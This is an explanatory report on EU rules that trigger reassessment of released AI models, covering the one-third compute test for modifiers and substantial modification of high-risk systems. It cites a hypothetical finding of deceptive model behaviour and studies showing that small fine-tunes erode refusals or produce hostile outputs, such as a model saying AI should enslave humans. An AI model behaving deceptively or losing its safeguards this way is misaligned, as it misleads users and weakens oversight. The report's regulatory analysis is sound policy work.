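# What counts as new information or a substantial modification in duties to reassess released AI models

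## What sets off a duty to reassess a released model

Companies that develop large AI models usually test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack into computer networks, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. The model then stays in use for months or years, during which the developer may update it, customers may adapt it, and researchers may discover things about it that nobody knew at release. Laws, industry codes, company policies and commercial contracts therefore require some developers to reassess the model, which means repeating or revising the risk assessment behind the release decision.

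A full reassessment takes staff, computing time and often outside testers, so few rules require one after every small update. Instead, the rules name a trigger, which is the event or finding that starts the duty. A trigger that is too sensitive forces a developer to redo its tests after a bug fix, while one that is not sensitive enough lets a model stay on the market when the evidence about it is out of date. Current triggers differ considerably in what they cover, and whether one applies often depends on the meaning of a single word such as "substantial" or "material".

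### Models, systems and providers

Much of the vocabulary comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act separates AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, in practice a very large set of numerical parameters called weights. A system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that sorts job applications.

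*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current definitions. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different downstream systems. A company can measure little of this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion that the developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model and that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that computers carry out during training, and their total is the model's training compute.

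A smaller class of general-purpose models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with good mitigations still poses the risks they address.

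"High-risk" is a separate category that applies to systems and their uses, regardless of model size. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among its examples. A small statistical model that ranks job applicants can therefore be part of a high-risk system, while one of the world's largest models, sold as a general assistant, need not be.

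Most duties fall on the provider, which is the person or company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Other companies often change what a provider has released, commonly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data so that its weights change. Elicitation, a broader term, means using prompts, tools, extra computing time, further training or scaffolding (software that runs a model repeatedly and feeds it the results of its own actions) to draw out what a model can do. Two teams with different elicitation methods can test the same model and reach very different conclusions about its abilities.

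### The parts of a trigger

Every trigger for reassessment requires a baseline, the assessment made before release, against which to judge whether something is new or has changed. For high-risk AI systems, the baseline is the initial conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that providers have an incentive to describe their systems broadly in that assessment and to foresee many future changes, so that fewer later changes count as unforeseen. The paper also notes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no such assessment, which leaves no baseline for comparison. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the nearest equivalent is the provider's own assessment of those risks.

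The later event compared with the baseline may be a change to the model's weights, a crossed numerical limit, an accident, or a newly published research paper.

The knowledge standard determines when that event begins to count. Suppose a researcher emails a developer evidence of a serious flaw and nobody opens the message for a month. If the rule depends on actual awareness, the duty has not yet begun. If it depends on what the developer should have known, the duty began when a competent company would have read the message. A rule based on reasonable grounds falls between the two. It requires the developer to have facts that would make a sensible person suspect the flaw, but not to have confirmed it. The Act itself contains more than one of these standards. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may investigate certain AI systems when it has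 "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Although those last words alone suggest actual awareness, the Commission reads them more strictly. It expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, monitor it throughout the model's life, and notify once they can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold.

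Most rules also set a threshold of importance. Some thresholds are numbers, such as one third of training compute in the Commission's guidelines on companies that modify somebody else's model. More often the threshold is described in words. The amended AI Act refers to a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, "significant changes" in the design of older systems, and a "material change" in the facts behind a decision of the AI Office. Of these terms, Article 3 of the Act defines only "substantial modification". The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models uses another phrase, a justification that is "materially undermined".

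Once triggered, a duty may require anything from notifying a regulator to reassessing the whole system. Deadlines range from a fixed number of days to phrases such as "without delay", and some provisions have none.

Under the guidelines, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may persuade the European Commission that the model nevertheless presents no systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, if it becomes known that they will, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The baseline is therefore the set of facts the Commission accepted, and the threshold is "substantial". The new notification must include all relevant information, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. The passage sets no deadline in days.

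### A changed model and changed knowledge

That condition also covers two quite different situations. Either the facts have changed since the decision, or they have stayed the same and somebody has discovered that the original account of them was wrong. Many rules cover only one of these situations.

The EU AI Act's definition of substantial modification begins with "a change to an AI system" after its release, so discovering a fault in an unchanged system does not qualify, however serious the fault is. For example, a CV-sorting tool might pass its conformity assessment and go on sale, and eight months later an auditor might find that it has ranked applicants with foreign degrees too low since the first day. If nobody has changed the weights, the code or the intended purpose, the provider does not have to repeat the conformity assessment on this ground. Other duties can still apply. Article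 3 describes a provider's post-market monitoring as a way to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, but correcting a fault is a different obligation from repeating the assessment.

A rule that depends on new findings has the opposite gap, because it can fail when a developer changes a model and does not test the result. For example, a company might replace its model with a compressed version that is cheaper to run, leave that version untested, and so have no new evidence of risk to trigger a reassessment.

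Some cases are hard to classify. CERRE describes a hospital that links AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, using that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The vendor of the risk estimator recalibrates it on newer patient data under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward monitor may now receive scores outside the range on which its own vendor validated it, and it may perform worse although nobody has altered it. A provider that watches only its own product could easily overlook such a change in the product's surroundings.

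New tools raise a similar difficulty. An existing model given a web browser and a program that lets it work through long tasks in stages may do things it failed to do in the baseline tests, even though its weights are the same. For the company that sells the combination, this is a change to a system, and CERRE lists both external tools and agent scaffolding among the system-level changes that may alter risk. For the developer of the underlying model, it looks more like new information about what the model could already do.

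The EU rules partly address this problem for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run (the main training run, which builds its general capabilities) through all later development by the same provider, before and after release. Throughout that period, the provider must continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. It must therefore keep monitoring the model even when the weights don't change. The trigger determines only when the provider must go beyond routine monitoring and revise its original assessment.

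### Which rules bind, and from when

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds the companies it covers without national legislation. It applies to any provider that places models on the EU market, wherever the provider is headquartered. US state laws also bind the developers they cover.

The Commission's guidelines have less force than the Act. They set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. A provider may depart from the guidelines if it is prepared to defend its own reading. The Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered to the Commission in July 2025, is voluntary. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page refers to providers that "choose to adhere" to it. A company that doesn't sign must still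 meet every duty in the Act and show in another way that it complies.

Developers also publish their own safety frameworks, with rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. These are company policies, and the company can normally rewrite them. They become enforceable only where a statute requires the developer to follow them or a contract incorporates them. A contract usually gives outsiders no right to insist on a reassessment.

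The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. It did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm's summary in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* makes clear. The main dates are these:

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers that release general-purpose AI models from this date on |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
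| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The EU AI Act's definition of substantial modification has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk requirements used to judge whether a change is substantial have not yet started to apply. When they do, most systems already on the market will remain exempt. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act applies to these older high-risk systems only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after the relevant date. New information about an unchanged system does not make the Act apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however,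 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed.

### Model M

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. Model M is a general-purpose AI model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its developer first released it after 2 August 2025 and sells it in the EU and the US. As a baseline, the developer assessed the model's risks before release, judged them acceptable with the safeguards in place, and recorded its reasons. It has not contested the presumption, so in the EU it has all the duties that apply to a model with systemic risk. Model M is not in itself a high-risk AI system, though a customer could build one with it.

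Five things follow its release:

- Outside researchers publish a paper reporting that Model M behaves deceptively in their tests. The developer's own tests had found nothing of the sort, and the model has not changed since.
- A new tool setup raises Model M's capabilities well above those in the baseline assessment. The weights are the same as on the day of release.
- A similar model from another company causes an incident. Model M played no part in it, but the two models resemble each other closely enough to raise the question whether it could have happened with Model M.
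- A customer fine-tunes Model M with 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the compute in the original training, and a twentieth of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a marker for general-purpose models in the first place. The amount of compute reveals nothing about what the customer trained the model to do.
- The developer releases a successor from a new pre-training run, so that on the Commission's reading it is a separate model with a lifecycle of its own. Model M stays on sale beside it, with its original assessment.

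## The one-third compute test for those who modify another company's model

Model M's developer assessed its own version, not the one its customer fine-tuned. If the customer's version carries different risks, somebody has to assess them, and the AI Act does not settle who. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to general-purpose models being "modified or fine-tuned into new models" but leaves open when the company that made the change becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties. The Commission gave its answer in its guidelines of July 2025.

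### From a significant change to a fraction

In the guidelines, a downstream modifier is anyone who changes a general-purpose model, other than the original provider or someone acting on its behalf. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It cites the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

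The Commission chose training compute as an indicator because companies can calculate it. A modifier should expect to be a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission calls this criterion "indicative", which leaves room for argument. It uses the same word for the 10^23 FLOP marker for general-purpose models, but there it specifies that a model above the marker may lack the necessary generality and that one below it may have it. The passage on modifiers has no such exceptions. If a company uses very little compute but greatly increases a model's systemic risk, it would probably count as a provider under the general standard but not under the compute threshold. The guidelines contain no rule for that conflict beyond a general reminder that every case needs its own assessment. The Commission is less cautious in its published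 questions and answers, where it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates these with using more than a third of the original compute. A company planning a fine-tune will probably rely on that simpler version.

According to a footnote in the guidelines, control of the weights may also be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an application programming interface (API), where the customer sends in data and the developer does the training and keeps the weights. If Model M's customer fine-tunes it this way, the change may count as the developer's own, in which case the one-third test does not apply. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final text with the April 2025 consultation paper, shows that the one-third fraction was already in the draft. The final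 version added an explicit statement that it applies only to downstream actors.

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because the same modification costs more on a larger model. For some large language models, the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. If a modifier trains all the parameters of the same model on further data, P cancels out, so the modifier meets the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. One model in the guidelines' annex was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its modifier would need to train on more than 1.1 trillion.

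The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". It expects a modification this large to change the model enough that regulators and downstream companies need new documentation, and to involve enough new training data to raise copyright questions. It cites no experiment showing that significant change begins near one third rather than at a tenth or a thousandth.

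The July 2025 text still appears to be current, although some later summaries suggest otherwise. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another, but the thresholds and deadlines it describes are those of 2025. In August 2026, the Swedish version of the European Commission's download page, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still listed only the documents of 18 July 2025, so the later dates are probably mistakes. The AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions, including a section on modified and fine-tuned models, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Such answers explain the guidelines without amending them. The Commission has reserved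 the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as experience accumulates.

### Which compute counts

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, the European Commission uses cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission wrote both definitions for whole models and refers companies that modify a model to them. (The reference leads to paragraph 115, which concerns enforcement dates, but the definitions are in paragraph 118.) A company that modifies Model M should therefore presumably use cumulative compute.

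| Counts towards cumulative compute | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training behind any other weights merged into the model | Training a "teacher" model whose outputs the model learns from |

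Developers may also leave out the compute used for failed experiments that produced only lessons for their staff, and for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training.

These rules can give odd results. Suppose a company averages Model M's weights with those of a similar model that another developer trained using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The averaging takes almost no compute. But if the company has to count the training behind the imported weights, as the annex suggests, its total is 40% of Model M's compute, which is above the one-third threshold. By contrast, a company that trains Model M on the outputs of a much stronger model must count the compute used to generate those outputs, if the data stay private, but not the far larger amount used to train the stronger model. If the data were published, the company wouldn't have to count the compute used to generate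 them either.

Some changes add very little to the compute that the test measures. For example, a company can quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision, or add tools and scaffolding without further training.

### The numbers for Model M

The threshold for modifying Model M is one third of its 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP. In a worked example in the guidelines, 370,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, amount to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chip runs at half its theoretical speed. At that rate, a modification would need about 9.4 million chip-hours to reach the threshold, or 10,000 chips running for nearly six weeks. The customer's fine-tune of 5 × 10^21 FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours.

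However, the customer may not know Model M's compute figure. The developer has to report it to the Commission, but that does not make it public. The European Commission's summary of the documentation duties lists computational resources in the file for authorities, but not among the items that downstream companies receive.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines provide a fallback threshold. The threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model carries systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for other general-purpose models.

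| Modification of Model M | Share of original compute | Original compute known (limit 1.67 × 10^25) | Original compute unknown (limit 3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.01% | Below, at 0.03% of the limit | Below, at 0.15% of the limit |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% | Below, at 30% of the limit | Above, at 150% of the limit |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Above | Above |

The legal status of the modification in the middle row depends on whether the modifier knows the original model's training compute. The fallback is stricter than the ordinary test for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the gap grows with that compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore expose its customers to duties they would otherwise avoid. The fallback is more lenient than the ordinary test for a model that the Commission has designated as a systemic risk despite its lower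 compute. If the original compute was 6 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the ordinary limit is 2 × 10^24, but a modifier who doesn't know the original figure may use up to 3.3 × 10^24.

Modifiers have an interest in estimating the original model's compute, and the guidelines let them base the estimate on either chip use or the model's architecture. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30% if the company records its assumptions. For Model M, that margin allows estimates from 3.5 × 10^25 to 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which put the threshold between about 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25. A modification of 1.5 × 10^25 could fall above or below the threshold, so a modifier that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to choose a high estimate.

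### Duties above the line

Crossing the threshold makes the modifier a provider, with duties that depend on the original model. It does not oblige Model M's developer to repeat its assessment.

If that model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the duties apply only to the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

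The consequences are much heavier for Model M. The European Commission presumes that a model modified on this scale has capabilities as advanced as the original's, so the result is also a model with systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission and state how much compute it used and how it arrived at the figure. It must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. Orrick says modifiers' obligations are limited to the modification, but the guidelines state that limit only in their passage on ordinary models. The limit would also be hard to apply here, because a modified model's danger comes from its old and new abilities together.

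The Commission can now penalise a modifier that ignores these duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A modifier that stays below the threshold has none of these duties under the guidelines. The customer whose fine-tune used 5 × 10^21 FLOP does not have to submit a notification or carry out a risk assessment, whatever the training data were. If the customer builds a high-risk system with the model, separate rules apply to that system.

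### Several modifications in a row

Suppose a company modifies Model M four times, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Each round uses 10% of the original compute, but together they use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40%. The guidelines refer to "the modification" in the singular and contain no rule on whether to add the rounds together.

The case for adding the rounds of modification together is strong when one company is responsible for all of them. The underlying standard concerns how much the model has changed, and dividing one long training run into four does not make the final model any less different. The Commission's broader definition of compute is also cumulative. But a company may modify a model several times over two years for unrelated reasons, and nothing in the text indicates that the totals accumulate. It is also unclear what the later rounds should be compared with. If the "original model"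 is the version the company had before each round, the first round raises the base to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the allowance grows with every further round.

Modifications are harder to handle when different companies make them in turn. Three firms could each add 10^25 FLOP to the previous firm's version of Model M. The last version would contain new training worth 60% of the original, though no single firm would have added more than a third. The last firm may not know what the others did, and making it responsible for their work could be unfair. A shared register of models and their modifications would at least make such chains visible.

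The test has another gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. If a company modifies a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP by adding 2.5 × 10^24, it adds about 31% of the original compute, which is under one third, but brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The modified model should then be presumed to pose systemic risk because of its cumulative compute, but under the indicative criterion the company that pushed it over the threshold isn't its provider. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could respond that crossing the threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk, but the guidelines don't address the case.

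These gaps let a company deliberately avoid the duties by splitting a training run, spreading the work over several firms or relying on kinds of compute that need not count. The guidelines don't explicitly prohibit this, so the Commission would have to rely on the general standard of significant change and argue that the one-third figure is only indicative. For now, this is probably a minor problem, because few companies have the thousands of chips needed to get near Model M's threshold. Far more modifications use a tiny fraction of the permitted compute, so the companies making them have no reason to split the work.

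### What a small fine-tune can change

The European Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it would change systemic risk, so the modifier has to do the assessment. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications well enough to cover them in its own assessment, but experiments with small fine-tunes make that doubtful.

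Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary public collections of instructions and answers. They then gave the models a fixed set of harmful requests and measured how often the answers were seriously harmful. The rate rose from about 5% to more than 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to more than 15% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. The training data had not been chosen to cause harm, so a company could weaken a model's safeguards this way without noticing.

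In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model eight selected open questions unrelated to code. It gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the unmodified model gave none. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Both sets of examples contained insecure code, so the amount and content of the code could not explain the difference.

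Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, 6,000 examples contain 6 million tokens. The modifier of the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex would need more than 180,000 times as many tokens to reach the one-third threshold.

Both experiments show that very little compute can substantially change a model's behaviour. Such a change could matter a great deal for a model as capable as Model M, whose assessment may rest partly on its refusal to help with dangerous tasks. But the results are limited as evidence about systemic risk, because a model that gives harmful answers more often is not necessarily able to cause large-scale harm, and neither experiment was designed to show that a small fine-tune adds dangerous knowledge.

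Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, 2025) know of no technique that would let the original developer calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could shift the model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. If they are right, the original provider cannot reliably foresee the effects of small modifications either, and the Commission's reason for moving responsibility at one third also applies to modifications well below that threshold.

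The European Commission defends its threshold mainly on grounds of proportionality. In its questions and answers, it presents the high threshold as a way to let "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive burden. A spokesperson, quoted by The Stack, pointed out that many businesses in the EU do not develop their own general-purpose models. The concern is reasonable, because if a fine-tune of 5 × 10^21 FLOP met the threshold, a small firm that adapts Model M to answer customers' emails would have to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks as the largest AI developers do. Few such firms could do this, and most of their modifications are probably harmless.

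The argument shows why small modifiers should not carry a full provider's duties, but it is a weaker reason to exempt them from all testing. A modifier could, for instance, rerun a short set of safety tests supplied by the original developer and report any large drop. This would take much less work than a full assessment and would catch the kind of change that Qi and colleagues measured.

### Judging by behaviour instead of compute

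Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing what the original and modified models do, and treat compute as one possible shortcut. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, as part of a collection that the European Commission (2025) says informed the guidelines. The study does not represent the Commission's views.

Their preferred method starts with a capability profile, a set of scores for a model in four broad cognitive domains. The evaluator tests the original and modified models and adds up the differences between their scores in each domain, counting a drop the same as a gain. If the total exceeds a chosen limit, the modified model counts as new, or at least meets one condition for being new.

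Adding the differences helps detect change that builds up over successive modifications. Suppose the limit is 1, and three fine-tunes each raise a different score by 0.4. Each fine-tune is under the limit, but the final model is over it, at 1.2 away from the original. A measure based only on the largest single difference would still give 0.4. The compute test has no comparable way to track how far a model has drifted.

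A second method compares the two models' answers question by question. It uses a score called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show anyway:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With an observed agreement of 0.9 and an expected agreement of 0.6, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between independent models. The two methods can give different results. For example, if a modified model answered every easy question as before but improved sharply on the hardest ones, its answers would look similar overall even though its capability profile had changed considerably.

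Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, and because the result depends less on the choice of questions. But they acknowledge that a profile is not suited to detecting a model that has improved only at a few specific tasks, and a dangerous improvement could be that narrow. A profile also measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. The model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned might score much the same before and after, even though its answers changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of a model's propensities but leave this to future work. Comparing answers on questions chosen for safety would be more likely to catch both problems.

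They also explain why compute is an unreliable proxy for how much a modification changes a model. Some fine-tuning methods update only a small set of added parameters and use much less compute than training the whole model, so equal amounts of compute can produce unequal changes. Removing skills or knowledge from a model is also much easier than adding them, so a threshold suited to new capabilities may be far too high for the loss of old ones. They propose taking the most common kinds of modification, varying them systematically on several models, and measuring how much the capability profiles change. A regulator would base a threshold on compute or another simple quantity only if it predicted the change well.

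The study leaves the threshold to policymakers, so it can't yet replace the one-third test. It also describes testing both models as "moderately burdensome", and the burden would be greater for a small company than for a large one. The compute test costs little and can be applied before training begins, whereas a behavioural test can be applied only once the modified model exists. The two tests could be used together, with the compute test determining who must notify in advance and a short behavioural test identifying smaller modifications that turn out to matter.

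In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note that regulating downstream developers directly could discourage innovation and is difficult because they are numerous, varied and increasing in number. They expect rules will have to require the original developers to limit the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. Direct duties for modifiers may still be justified where modifiers can raise risk to an unacceptable level despite those limits. Under that criterion, the customer's access to Model M and the safeguards around it would matter more than the 5 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer can inspect the training data and test the result when customers fine-tune through its API, but not when they fine-tune released weights themselves.

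Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using the AI Act's existing test for high-risk systems, which depends on whether a change affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. They concluded that the test cannot be applied directly to general-purpose models, because these models have no intended purpose.

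## Substantial modification of high-risk AI systems

The provider of a high-risk AI system must state the system's intended purpose. Training compute is not part of the test for substantial modification of these systems, so changing one setting in a CV-sorting tool may require a new assessment, while a large retraining run may not.

### The definition

Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, sets three conditions for a substantial modification. The system must change after its release. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. The change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

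The word "affected" sets a low threshold, because a change can affect compliance without making the system non-compliant. The threshold is even lower in the Act's preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

Read literally, the definition also covers improvements. Retraining a CV-sorting tool to make it more accurate, for example, affects its compliance with the accuracy requirement. A provider could reply that recital 128 follows the established notion of substantial modification in EU product law, which is narrower. Under the Blue Guide's test, as CERRE summarises it, the change to a product's performance, purpose or type must be unforeseen, the nature of the hazard must have changed or the risk increased, and someone must then supply the product or put it into service.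 Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. But the Blue Guide is not binding, and Article 3(23) does not require an increase in risk.

The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Under Article 3(12), the evidence for it includes the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials, so all of these can help define the baseline. CERRE reads the Act as implying that moving from one Annex III use to another is a substantial modification, but finds it unclear whether the same is true when a provider or customer expands the purpose within a single listed use.

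It can also be unclear when a change has taken place. Providers often send a random share of users to a new version and compare its results with those of the current one. CERRE points out that a regulator could treat such a test in a live high-risk service as either development or the deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts development and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration and participants' informed consent.

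### Who has to reassess

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies even if the current deployer, the organisation using the system, keeps using it. The provision sets no deadline in days, but recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one, so the assessment presumably has to come before anyone puts the modified version on the market or into service. For the new assessment, the Blue Guide lets a manufacturer reuse tests and documents on aspects that the modification did not affect.

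The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the assessment itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus. The provider that wrote the baseline therefore also decides first whether a later change departs from it, although the authorities can disagree.

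If another company makes the substantial modification, Article 25(1) makes that company the provider. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the legal newsletter datalawgy lists two other ways to take on a provider's duties. A company can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, or change the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

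The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The European Union also made breaches of these duties punishable by a fine. The duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception suits a general chatbot better than a CV-sorting tool, because the latter is high-risk from the start.

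CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the modification. A vendor could therefore keep updating its product without knowing that a customer has become the legal provider of one copy.

Changing the purpose matters most for general-purpose systems. If a customer connects to an assistant built on Model M, writes a prompt template for ranking CVs, and sells the result as a recruitment tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has changed no weights and used no training compute. The answer is less clear if a company gives the same assistant to all its employees and some HR staff begin using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold in such cases would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. It also considers Article 25 poorly suited to cases where an assistant that can plan and use tools ranks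 applicants as one step in a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment.

### Changes planned in advance

A change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment is not a substantial modification, even if it affects compliance. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 specifically exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the time of the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed these changes at that time, not just described them.

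For example, a tool might adjust its rankings every night based on recruiters' feedback. If the provider documented how the adjustment works, tested its likely effects and set limits, changes within those limits do not require a new conformity assessment. A change beyond those limits could create a risk that the provider never assessed.

The recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, which may not cover a tool that an engineer retrains by hand once a year. If it doesn't, the provider has to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned", which do not expressly require prior testing. A regulator would probably still expect similar evidence, since it would be odd to demand less of a provider just because a person started the retraining.

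### A recruitment tool

CERRE's June 2026 paper, by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, applies the definition to hypothetical cases and recommends that routine updates should normally fall outside it. This would save work for companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. CERRE also discusses drafts with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. It states that these members and other participants bear no responsibility for the contents.

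In the main case, a retailer buys a tool that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The HR department reconfigures it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Promotion is a different use from recruitment, and nobody trained or validated the original model on the new data. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate the changes in its initial assessment. The retailer would then be the provider of the modified tool.

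The four variants are harder. In the first, the retailer adds no data or functions but uses the tool for all its vacancies, including those for accountants and managers. The retailer can argue that it has only used the tool outside the instructions and that there has been no "change to an AI system", because nobody has changed the software. But the vendor assessed the tool for entry-level jobs, and the test in recital 128 is only whether the intended purpose has changed. The assessment contains little evidence about the new use, because the qualities that make a good shop assistant may not make a good accountant.

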